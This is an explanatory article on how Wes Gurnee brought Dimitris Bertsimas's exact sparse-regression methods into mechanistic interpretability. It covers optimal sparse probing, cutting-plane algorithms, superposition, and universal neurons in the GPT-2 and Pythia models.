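# How Dimitris Bertsimas's operations research group contributed to mechanistic interpretability through Wes Gurnee

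## The people, the papers and who did what

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internals to work out what computations it performs. Operations research is the mathematics of making the best choice under constraints, such as which routes, schedules or variables to pick from a very large number of possibilities. Wes Gurnee combined the two at MIT in the early 2020s, as a doctoral student of the operations researcher Dimitris Bertsimas. Bertsimas and his collaborators had developed methods for finding the best small set of variables for a prediction. Gurnee applied those methods to language models, using the models' neurons as the variables. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside MIT, co-supervised the work. Gurnee has since joined the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

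Bertsimas has been on the MIT faculty since 1988 and holds a chair in operations research at the Sloan School of Management. His website counts more than 350 scientific papers and, as of 2025, 106 completed doctoral theses that he supervised. His interests range from air traffic to cancer therapy. Under machine learning, he lists sparse regression first, which is fitting a model that predicts an outcome from only a few of the available variables. *On algorithms, life, and learning* (Dizikes, 2026), a report on a lecture he gave at MIT in March 2026, describes a more typical example of his work, scheduling ships through the Panama Canal. Other methods targeted up to 48 ships a day and sometimes ran into serious trouble, while Bertsimas's approach settled on 45, a number that "was always feasible".

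Gurnee studied at MIT's Operations Research Center and worked with Bertsimas on differential equations before turning to language models. Nanda already worked in interpretability and had co-written some of Anthropic's early papers on how language models compute. He also wrote TransformerLens, the software library Gurnee used for the experiments described below. Nanda gave his affiliation as independent in 2023. By January 2025, when he and many others published the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), he was at Google DeepMind.

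### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers, also called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLPs process each position separately. Both read from a vector of numbers at each position and add their output back to it.

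Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the output of an MLP layer for an input vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

where the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and the biases $\mathbf{b}$ hold numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A neuron is one entry of the vector that comes out of $\sigma$. Its activation is $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$, with its own row of input weights $\mathbf{w}$ and its own bias $b$. In the models that Gurnee studied, $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. Take a neuron with weights (3, −1) and bias −0.5. For the input (2, 1) the sum is 6 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.5, and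 the neuron is strongly active. For the input (0, 2) the sum is −2.5, and the activation is about −0.02, which is practically silence. Real inputs have hundreds or thousands of entries, and one of the GPT-2 models in the 2024 paper has 98,304 neurons.

A neuron's input weights determine which texts activate it, and its output weights determine what it then adds to the running vector. There is a reason to study individual neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them, because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. This makes the individual entries preferred axes, which training may line up with something meaningful. The running vector between layers has no such preferred axes.

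In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this text is French", though they note that the field has no agreed definition. The standard tool for finding a feature is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. To probe for French, a researcher feeds the model passages in French and other languages, records the activations in one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the language from them. If the classifier works on new passages, that layer contains information about the language, though the model may not use it. An ordinary probe uses every neuron in the layer, while a *k*-sparse probe uses at most *k* of them, so a probe with *k* = 1 identifies a single neuron.

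In the simplest case, each neuron would represent one feature. A neuron that is active only on French text is monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. For example, one neuron in the 2023 paper is active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

Polysemantic neurons follow from superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions to hold them. For example, if a layer has four neurons and each feature activates two of them, the six possible pairs can represent six features, such as two-word phrases. "Social security" might activate neurons 1 and 2, "prime factors" neurons 1 and 3, and a third phrase neurons 1 and 4. Neuron 1 would then respond to three unrelated phrases, and only the pair of active neurons would identify the phrase. If the phrase on neurons 1 and 2 occurred together with the phrase on neurons 3 and 4, all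 four neurons would be active, just as they would be for the phrases on 1 and 3 and on 2 and 4. Researchers call this interference. Gurnee and colleagues point out that two-word phrases suit this arrangement well because only one of them can end at any given position in a text.

Superposition also makes the most natural way to interpret a neuron, looking at the passages where it is most active, unreliable. For the "prime factors" neuron, Gurnee and colleagues ran 10 billion tokens through the model and found that 16 of the 20 strongest activations fell on the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 passages would conclude that the neuron responds to one fragment of German. Automated interpretation has the same problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2.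 The explanations tracked the actual activations closely (a correlation of at least 0.8) for more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority, partly because many neurons match no human concept or match several.

### From differential equations to language models

The first paper in the sequence, *Learning Sparse Nonlinear Dynamics via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, appeared in June 2022, some months before Gurnee published on mechanistic interpretability. Bertsimas and Gurnee, its only authors, worked on recovering the equations that govern a physical system from measurements of it. They replaced the usual approximate search for the right terms with an exact one. Their stated ultimate goal was interpretable models that are "as simple as possible, but no simpler".

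That winter Gurnee joined the third cohort of MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established mentors. The cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, and ran for six weeks online and then two months in Berkeley, California. According to his MATS profile, *Wes Gurnee*, he worked there under Nanda on methods for extracting concepts out of superposition. The sparse probing paper, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, followed in May 2023, with Gurnee as first author, Nanda as second and Bertsimas as last. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks MATS, then called SERI MATS, "for facilitating the collaborations that started the project". They also thank Chris Olah, with whom Gurnee later published at Anthropic.

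*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* came out in January 2024. It is about neurons that have a close counterpart in models trained from other random starting points, and Nanda and Bertsimas were its senior authors. Between the two papers, in October 2023, Gurnee and Max Tegmark, also of MIT, published a study of how language models represent space and time. Bertsimas was not an author of that study.

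All of this went into the doctoral thesis, Gurnee (2025), *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*. MIT's record lists Bertsimas as the advisor and says the thesis was submitted on 28 January 2025 and issued in February 2025. (Bertsimas's own list of students puts it in 2024, possibly the year of the defence.) The second chapter adapts optimal sparse classification to probing neural networks, the third catalogues universal neurons, and the fourth covers space and time. The fifth returns to the method of the 2022 paper, then uses it to study how language models pick up the behaviour of a dynamical system from examples in their input. It is the only chapter that directly combines the work on differential equations with the work on language models. Although the degree was in operations research, the thesis has a stated purpose that comes from AI safety, which is to prepare the ground for monitoring,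 controlling and aligning powerful AI systems.

MATS says Gurnee joined Anthropic's interpretability team "after grad school" but gives no date. He moved between the publication of two papers. In August 2024 he still gave MIT as his affiliation on *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). He was then first author of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study published on 21 October 2025. The dates of his thesis make it plausible that he started around the beginning of 2025, but no first-hand source confirms this.

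### The division of labour

Both joint papers on neurons end with a statement of what each author did. According to the 2023 statement, Gurnee "proposed, led, and executed most of the research" and wrote the paper. Nanda supervised most of the technical and methodological work, helped to interpret the results and look for flaws in them, and shaped the main narrative. Matthew Pauly, then at Harvard, built the first version of the software for collecting activations and led the experiments on facts about people. Katherine Harvey and Dmitrii Troitskii examined particular groups of neurons in more depth. Bertsimas "inspired, supported, and advised the investigation" and edited the text.

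The contribution statement in the 2024 paper is shorter and describes a smaller role for Bertsimas. Gurnee again led the project, did most of the analysis and wrote most of the paper. Theo Horsley of Cambridge led the part on neurons that switch attention off. Nanda "gave frequent and detailed feedback on experiment design and analysis", and Bertsimas "supported the project and edited the paper". The words "inspired" and "advised" no longer appear. This is weak evidence that his role shrank, because contribution statements are brief and polite by convention, but it fits the paper's content. The central measurement is a correlation between pairs of neurons, which requires none of the optimization methods for which Bertsimas is known.

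"Supported" could mean money, time, or an advisor's willingness to let a student in operations research write about language models. The one firm fact about funding is that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research, partly supported Gurnee during the 2024 work with an early career grant. MIT's Supercloud provided the computing for both papers.

In the 2023 paper, Gurnee and colleagues draw on recent advances in sparse prediction to select neurons exactly. They cite two papers for these advances, both by Bertsimas with Jean Pauphilet and Bart Van Parys. The citations are more definite evidence of Bertsimas's influence on the method than the word "inspired". Nanda directed the interpretability research day to day.

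### One student or a research group?

Nothing in the public record suggests that Bertsimas's group as a whole took up the interpretability of language models. Bertsimas's list in *Students* begins with 15 doctoral theses from 2023 to 2025, and only Gurnee's is on that subject. The others cover topics such as electricity markets, climate adaptation, medicine and robust optimization. Two are close to Gurnee's starting points, though neither title mentions language models: Nicholas Johnson wrote on sparse and low-rank matrix optimization, and Baptiste Rossi on learning nonlinear dynamics. The 2024 paper has four MIT authors besides Gurnee and Bertsimas, but none of the four is on the list as a current doctoral student or a recent graduate.

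Bertsimas's later work also suggests that his group did not start a programme in language model interpretability. His MIT Sloan faculty page lists 2026 publications on medicine, including one on the performance and explainability of AI systems for doctors. In the March 2026 lecture that Dizikes reported, he spoke about hospital stays, online courses and AI tools for teaching. The research interests on his website don't include language model interpretability. That list may be out of date, and a public lecture leaves out most of a career. Still, if the group had started such a programme, three years of theses should show some trace of it.

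How Gurnee came to change subject is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues say their primary motivation was to help ensure that AI systems are safe. That explains why the work seemed worth doing, but not whether the idea of probing with few neurons came from Bertsimas's group, from conversation with Nanda, or from Gurnee alone before he met Nanda. Neither Gurnee nor Bertsimas appears to have published an account of how this happened.

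There is a plausible link between the two subjects. In the 2022 paper, a model is interpretable because it is an equation with only a few terms, which a physicist can read. A language model can't be reduced to a few terms, but researchers can fit a short model, such as a *k*-sparse probe, to its activations and read that instead. Someone who had spent a year choosing the few right terms for an equation could well have seen finding the few right neurons as the same problem. It is undocumented whether Gurnee saw it that way or came to language models out of concern about AI and then used the tools he had.

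## Choosing the best few neurons by exact optimization

Bertsimas calls a predictive model interpretable when it is small enough for a person to read, such as a formula with five terms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to explain what an already trained language model computes, when the model is far too large to read.

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) formalize the aim of a readable model. They build a model in small steps, such as changing one coefficient of a linear formula or adding one split to a decision tree, and measure its complexity by the number of steps. For a linear formula, that is the number of nonzero coefficients. The fundamental problem is "finding the highest-performing model at a given level of interpretability". Many practitioners instead keep a black box and explain it afterwards, for example by fitting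 a simpler model to it. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that the simpler model can behave very differently from the original on some inputs. Bertsimas and Zhuo (2020) give the practical motive in *Interpretable AI*, a set of slides for a company, where they write that decision makers need models they "can stand behind with confidence".

The number of coefficients is only a rough measure of how easy a model is to understand. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019) acknowledges that practitioners may not find sparse models more interpretable. In one of its examples, the best formula for a child's age is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, both on standardized scales. The formula has just two terms, but the minus sign is puzzling because heavier children tend to be older.

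### The cardinality constraint

In a *k*-sparse probe, the small readable model is a formula over at most *k* neurons. Suppose a researcher has recorded the activations of *p* neurons on *n* tokens. Each token has a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is not. A probe gives token *i* the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i + b$ and predicts that the feature is present if the score is positive. The best *k*-sparse probe solves

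$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i+b)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_0\le k.$$

The loss $\ell$ penalizes bad scores. Gurnee's exact method uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-yu)$ for a score $u$, which is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The middle term is the regularization, which discourages large weights and is stronger when $\gamma$ is smaller. $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights, and the limit on this number is called the cardinality constraint.

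Without that constraint the problem is convex, which means that if no small change improves a solution, it is the best one overall. Standard software solves such problems quickly. With the constraint, the researcher also has to choose which neurons to use. One layer of the largest model in the 2023 paper has 16,384 neurons, so there are more than $10^{29}$ possible sets of eight.

The problem is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. But many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. The problem can be solved by mixed-integer optimization, in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 1 for using a neuron and 0 for leaving it out. Bertsimas and Gurnee argue that researchers should reconsider what they assume is tractable, because better hardware and software have made mixed-integer optimization more than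 a trillion times faster since 1990.

The usual way around this difficulty is Lasso, which replaces the limit on the number of nonzero weights with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This problem is convex, and its solution sets many weights to exactly zero, because giving even a small weight to a variable that barely improves the fit adds more penalty than it removes error. However, the penalty also makes the useful weights too small.

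In *Sparse Classification* (2017), Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys compared Lasso with an exact method on simulated data, where they knew which variables mattered. Given enough data, both methods found all the relevant variables, but Lasso also kept including irrelevant ones. In the abstract of a talk at the MIT Operations Research Center, Bertsimas attributes Lasso's success mainly to robustness, rather than to sparsity, as is widely believed.

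### Why ranking neurons one by one can fail

In most earlier work on probing single neurons, researchers scored each neuron separately and kept the top *k*. A common score is the mean difference, the neuron's average activation on tokens with the feature minus its average on tokens without it.

Suppose there are four positive tokens, four negative tokens and three neurons whose activation is always 0 or 1. Neurons A and B are active on positives 1 to 3, neuron C is active only on positive 4, and none of them is active on a negative token. The mean differences are 0.75 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, so a ranking with *k* = 2 selects A and B. But B is active on the same tokens as A, so the resulting probe misses positive 4.

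Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is 1. Its recall, the share of positive tokens that it finds, is 0.75. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is $2 \times 1 \times 0.75 / 1.75$, or about 0.86. A and C together separate the classes perfectly, with an F1 of 1. The ranking fails because it scores each neuron in isolation, while a neuron's value depends on which others are in the set.

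### The cutting-plane algorithm

The exact method in *Sparse Classification* searches over whole subsets of neurons without trying every subset. It represents a subset by a vector $\mathbf{s}$ with one entry per neuron, 1 for "use" and 0 for "leave out". The function $c(\mathbf{s})$ gives the lowest value of the objective above that a probe can reach with only those neurons. Computing $c(\mathbf{s})$ for a fixed subset is an ordinary convex problem.

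Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys then rewrite the cost in its dual form, an equivalent maximization with one number $\alpha_i$ for each token:

$$c(\mathbf{s})=\max_{\alpha:\ \sum_i\alpha_i=0}\ \Big[-D(\alpha)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{j}s_j\,(\mathbf{X}_j\cdot\alpha)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{X}_j$ contains the activations of neuron *j* on all the tokens, and $D(\alpha)$ is the sum of a transformed version of the loss over the tokens. With the hinge loss, $\alpha_i$ is zero for tokens that the probe classifies correctly by a large enough margin, and can be nonzero only for tokens that it misclassifies or classifies correctly by a small margin.

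For any fixed $\alpha$, the expression in brackets is linear in $\mathbf{s}$. The maximum of a set of linear functions is always convex, so $c(\mathbf{s})$ is convex if the entries of $\mathbf{s}$ may take values between 0 and 1. Its slope in the direction of neuron *j* is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_j}=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(\mathbf{X}_j\cdot\alpha^*)^2,$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the solution for the current subset. One calculation gives the slope for every neuron, including those outside the subset. The slope tends to be steep for a neuron that is active on the tokens the current probe handles badly, which is exactly the information that a one-by-one ranking lacks.

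A convex function never falls below its tangent. The cost and slopes at one subset $\mathbf{s}$ therefore give a lower bound on the cost of any other subset $\mathbf{s}'$:

$$c(\mathbf{s}')\ \ge\ c(\mathbf{s})+\sum_{j}\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_j}\,(s'_j-s_j).$$

This inequality is a cut. The algorithm collects cuts until they rule out any improvement:

1. Start from some subset. The paper uses Lasso to choose it.
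2. Compute the cost and the slopes for this subset, and add the resulting cut to the list.
3. Use a mixed-integer solver to find the allowed subset with the lowest cost according to the cuts so far. That value, $\eta$, is a lower bound on the true cost of every allowed subset.
4. Stop if $\eta$ has reached the true cost of the subset just found. Otherwise, return to step 2 with that subset.

When the loop stops, the solver has a subset and a proof that no other subset does better. The loop always ends because the number of subsets is finite, but it may take very long. In practice, the solver adds the cuts during a single search instead of restarting each round.

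In the example of the three neurons above, with *k* = 2 and $\gamma$ = 10, the solver can start from A and B. The best probe gives each a weight of 1, with a bias of −1. Positive 4 then has a score of −1 and a loss of 2, and regularization adds 0.1, so the cost is 2.1. The slopes are −0.05 for A, −0.05 for B and −5 for C. According to this cut, replacing B with C could lower the cost to −2.85. This bound is far too low, but it leads the solver to try A and C, whose true cost is 0.4, all of it from regularization. The slopes there are −0.2 for each of the three neurons, and the new cut gives at least 0.4 for every pair, so the solver can stop without computing the cost of B and C.

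The paper's main real-world test was to tell two types of tumour apart using gene activity in 1,145 lung cancer patients, with 14,858 genes as the candidate variables. Exact sparse logistic regression used 50 genes, where Lasso used 171. Its AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random case of one type above a random case of the other, was slightly lower, at 0.982 against 0.987. With the hinge loss, which Gurnee later used, the exact method used 30 genes against 172 and had a slightly higher AUC, 0.975 against 0.970.

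The solver ran much faster with more data. In simulations with 1,000 variables, it needed thousands of cuts on small samples and hit a three-minute limit, while on large samples it needed fewer than twenty cuts and a few seconds. It usually found the best subset early and spent most of its time proving that it was the best. If a run is stopped before the proof is complete, its answer may still be optimal, but the user has no proof.

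### Exact selection for equations of motion

Gurnee first used exact selection in the 2022 paper with Bertsimas on equations of motion. The paper improves a method called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). In SINDy, a researcher records the state of a system over time, estimates how fast each variable is changing, and lists candidate terms that might explain the change. A regression then selects a few of them. For example, one of the three equations in the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, is $dz/dt = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$. If the candidates are all products of up to two variables, there are ten terms, and the regression should select only $xy$ and $z$.

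The original SINDy algorithm fits all the terms, deletes those with coefficients below a threshold, and repeats. This can delete a term that belongs in the equation but has a small coefficient. Bertsimas and Gurnee instead gave each term a 0-or-1 variable, limited how many could be 1, and had a commercial solver find the best combination. The solver tracks the best equation found so far and a lower bound on the error of any allowed equation, and stops when the best equation's error equals that bound.

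They tested this on nine standard systems, typically with 50 random starting conditions per setting. The exact method was better at finding the correct terms, especially with little or noisy data, and took only seconds. Physicists can also add known laws, such as conservation of energy, as constraints. They concluded that heuristics, which are fast rules without a guarantee, are "unnecessary, and ultimately, inadequate" for this kind of problem.

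The problems were small, however. A system with six variables and terms up to the fifth power has only 462 candidates, and general-purpose solvers could handle a few thousand. For larger problems, Bertsimas and Gurnee pointed to specialized techniques such as outer approximation, the family that includes the cutting-plane algorithm. The 2023 probing paper uses that algorithm, so Gurnee kept exact selection but used a different solution technique.

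Liu, Boullé and colleagues found in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* that the language model LLaMA-2 can continue a series of measurements from a physical system without extra training, and that its predictions improve as the input gets longer. Gurnee studied this ability with the improved SINDy method in the fifth chapter of the thesis, and found internal representations that track the state of the system.

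### Optimal sparse probing and its guarantee

For the 2023 paper, Gurnee and colleagues adapted the cutting-plane algorithm to choose neurons, a method they call optimal sparse probing (OSP). For each feature and layer, they first keep the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference. The algorithm then searches for the best *k* of these under the hinge loss, with a 60-second limit. Finally, they discard the weights it found and fit a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons.

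An exact method helps with a problem that earlier researchers had raised about probing individual neurons. If a probe on the top two neurons of a ranking performs badly, either no two neurons predict the feature well or the ranking put the wrong two at the top. A proof that the chosen pair is the best rules out the second explanation, so exact selection is most useful when the probe performs badly.

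However, the proof covers only the 50 preselected neurons, which still leaves about 540 million subsets when *k* = 8. The preselection uses the same one-by-one ranking that fails in the three-neuron example, so it could discard a neuron like C, which is valuable only in combination with others, before the exact search begins. The proof also applies to the regularized hinge loss on the training data, not the F1 score on new data. The solver produces a proof only if it finishes in time, and at larger *k* it often did not.

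Strong regularization can change which neurons are optimal. Gurnee and colleagues say that they often had to set the regularization fairly high for the algorithm to finish quickly. In the three-neuron example, strengthening it by lowering $\gamma$ from 10 to 1 makes A and B the optimal pair, with an objective value of 3 against 3.5 for A and C. Two identical neurons can split one large weight into two smaller ones, which lowers the penalty. The solver would then correctly prove that A and B minimize the regularized objective, even though they are the worse pair.

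Gurnee and colleagues compared OSP with simpler methods on more than 100 features in seven language models. They took the best layer for each feature and averaged the F1 scores on new data:

| Selection method | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1-regularized logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
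| OSP | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

At *k* = 1 there are no combinations to choose between, and OSP does no better than the mean difference. At *k* = 5 and *k* = 8 it scores about 0.01 higher but takes roughly 180 times as long to run. L1-regularized logistic regression, which applies the Lasso penalty to all the neurons and keeps those with the largest weights, matches OSP at *k* = 5 and does slightly better at *k* = 8. The comparison slightly favors L1, which could choose from 1,024 preselected neurons while OSP could choose from only 50. Even so, the results give little reason to use OSP for accuracy alone. Cases like the three-neuron example can't have been common or severe enough among the preselected neurons to make much difference on average.

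Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is impressive how well such simple heuristics do. They suggest using fast heuristics to find the relevant layers and neurons, then exact methods "to improve and verify the solution". They recommend the mean difference when speed matters most and OSP when a researcher needs a formal guarantee.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues had identified the same weaknesses in exact solvers a year earlier, in *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022). They say that such solvers, including the one in *Sparse Classification*, are orders of magnitude slower than good heuristics and need relatively strong regularization to work well. They also say that exact solvers can't handle large numbers of variables or highly correlated ones, which is too sweeping given the lung cancer result with 14,858 genes. But the experience with OSP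 supports their criticisms about speed and regularization.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues' own method improves a subset by swapping one variable at a time, and stops when none of the swaps it tries helps. Starting from A and B in the example above, with $\gamma$ = 10, a single swap would reach a perfect pair. On a credit dataset with 1,917 variables and about 10,000 cases, the method produced an accurate 19-variable model in under five seconds. It does not prove that its answer is the best possible, but they suggest using that answer as the starting point for an exact solver, which is close to the two-stage approach Gurnee and colleagues proposed.

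For larger values of *k*, Gurnee and colleagues replaced OSP with a heuristic they introduced, called adaptive thresholding. It trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on these, and repeats with fewer each time. It resembles the original SINDy algorithm that Bertsimas and Gurnee had judged inadequate for finding equations, but it keeps a set number of neurons instead of using a fixed cutoff for the weights. A heuristic makes sense here because several sets of neurons may predict a feature almost equally well, whereas an equation of motion has one correct set of terms. Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to go from 256 neurons down to one when comparing how models of different sizes represent features.

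## What the MIT papers found inside language models

In the 2023 paper, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes mainly to pick out a few neurons, which they then examined by other means. They probed for more than 100 features in 10 categories, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, two-word phrases, and facts about people such as their occupation. The seven models they studied belong to Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons, which made it less than a tenth of the size of the leading models of 2023.

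### "Social security" and superposition

Pythia models process "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something quite different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such phrases. For each, they collected 2,000 snippets ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. They then probed the activations on the last token.

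Many single neurons separated a phrase from these near misses almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they were also active on many unrelated phrases. The paper's main example is a set of three neurons in one layer. Each is more active on "social security" than on phrases containing only one of the two words, but unrelated text can activate each of them even more strongly. The sum of the three activations, however, separates "social security" from all other text almost perfectly.

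To see why adding activations helps, suppose three neurons each have an activation of 3 on "social security" and 5 on a different unrelated phrase. Any threshold that catches "social security" on a single neuron also catches that neuron's unrelated phrase. The three activations sum to 9 on "social security" and 5 on each unrelated phrase, so a threshold of 7 on the sum catches only "social security".

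Neurons could also be polysemantic because features lie along directions unrelated to the individual neurons. Each neuron would then take part in many features even if the layer had room for all of them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by multiplying the activations by a random matrix, so that each new "neuron" was a random mixture of the real ones. They trained single-neuron probes on both versions and compared the best 50 from each, averaging over five random matrices. The real neurons predicted the phrases better than the mixtures, so individual neurons are meaningful units for this task.

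The control doesn't show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. To support that claim, Gurnee and colleagues argue that GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons, can probably recognise more people than that by name. This is plausible, but it is only an estimate.

The weights provide some further evidence. Gurnee and colleagues worked out what it takes to store *n* features in only two dimensions when exactly one feature is present at a time. They place the features at equal angles on a circle of radius $\alpha$. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product with that feature's vector, adds a bias *b*, and sets negative results to zero. The reading should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for its neighbours on the circle, which requires

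$$\alpha^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)},\qquad b=-\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n).$$

With five features, $\alpha^2$ is about 1.45 and *b* is about −0.45. With ten, they are about 5.24 and −4.24. Packing in more features therefore requires larger weights and more negative biases. The early layers of the Pythia models show this combination much more strongly than later layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because the construction is simplified and other causes could produce the same weights.

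### Neurons for French and for Go code

In the middle layers, the probes found neurons that seem to be monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues call them context neurons because they are active throughout a certain kind of text. One is active on French. Another, in the 1-billion-parameter model, is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

They tested these neurons by ablation, setting a neuron's activation to zero on every token, and measured the change in the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that comes next. In the smallest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised it by only 0.2%, so most of that model's processing of French must happen outside that neuron or have a backup.

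Gurnee and colleagues suggest that French has its own neuron, while "social security" doesn't, because the language of a text affects so many predictions that avoiding interference is worth a whole neuron. A text's language can also occur together with many similar features, unlike a two-word phrase.

### The effect of scale

Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but this varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few neurons as models grew, while the predictability of parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed. The smallest models represented some very simple features, such as capitalization, with fewer neurons than larger models did.

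Gurnee and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that models learn features in order of usefulness, so only larger models learn the rarer ones. The second is neuron splitting. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals then needs several neurons instead of one. Both explanations fit the results, but they didn't track individual neurons across model sizes, which would be a more direct test.

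### What a successful probe leaves open

Some features could not be detected well from a small set of neurons. For example, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron using a dataset of true and false statements. Probes that used few neurons did badly, and accuracy kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected unexpected endings in general rather than falsehood.

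Other probes found single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Yet ablating these neurons one at a time barely affected the model's ability to answer questions about those facts. Either earlier layers had already computed the fact, or other neurons carried the same information. A good probe score therefore doesn't show that the model uses a neuron to produce its answers.

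A high score also does not show that a neuron responds to only one feature. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare that a random sample of other text contains few of them. The French neuron has a milder version of this problem because it also activates on French names in other languages.

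It is also hard to tell superposition from composition, in which a feature is made up of other features. For example, five neurons together might predict whether a person is an athlete when no single neuron does. The five could be polysemantic neurons that represent "athlete" in superposition, or each could represent a different sport, such as football or baseball. Gurnee and colleagues check which neurons are active together. If each athlete activates only one, the "athlete" feature is a union of features for separate sports.

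This check fails when a feature combines several properties. For example, "living female soccer player" could activate one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer, and all three would be active together, as in superposition.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore added other checks. They computed a neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary and found that the "athlete" neurons respond to sports in general, and that the ice hockey neuron seems to respond to Canada. They also used the output weights to see which next tokens a neuron makes more likely. Neurons active at the end of a sentence mostly made capitalized words more likely, as expected, but also words such as "amazon" that often follow a full stop in web addresses. These checks took a lot of manual work and differed from case to case.

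### Neurons that recur across random seeds

In the 2024 paper, Gurnee and colleagues looked for interesting neurons without choosing features in advance. They reasoned that a neuron is more likely to be meaningful if it reappears in models trained from different random starting values, or seeds. They compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in seed, and ran 100 million tokens through each.

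For every neuron *i* in the first model, they computed the correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ between its activations and those of every neuron *j* in each of the other four models. They kept the highest correlation in each model. With so many candidates, some will match fairly well by chance, so they repeated the search after replacing the neurons of each layer with random mixtures, roughly a rotation of the layer. The excess correlation is the average difference between the two:

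$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\rho^{\,m}_{i,j}-\max_j\bar\rho^{\,m}_{i,j}\Big),$$

where *m* runs over the other four models and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with the mixtures. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6.

They called a neuron universal if this value was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, which is 1.27%, although the paper gives 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in a Pythia model and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Most neurons therefore have no close counterpart even in a model that differs only in its random seed. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does.

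The few universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. They tend to be silent on most text and strongly active on a little of it, as a monosemantic neuron would be. Gurnee and colleagues sorted them into families by what activates them or by their effect on the next token:

| Family | Behaviour | Example or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Active on one word or part of a word | The most common family, mostly in the first two layers |
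| Alphabet | Active on one letter, and less strongly on tokens that start with it | Found for 18 of 26 letters |
| Previous-token | Active depending on the token before | Active after a comma |
| Position | Active at certain positions, whatever the words | Mostly in the first three layers |
| Syntax | Active on a grammatical feature | Negation, plurals, verb forms |
| Semantic | Active on a topic or kind of text | Places in Japan |
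| Prediction | Makes a group of next tokens more likely | Years from 1700 to 2050 |
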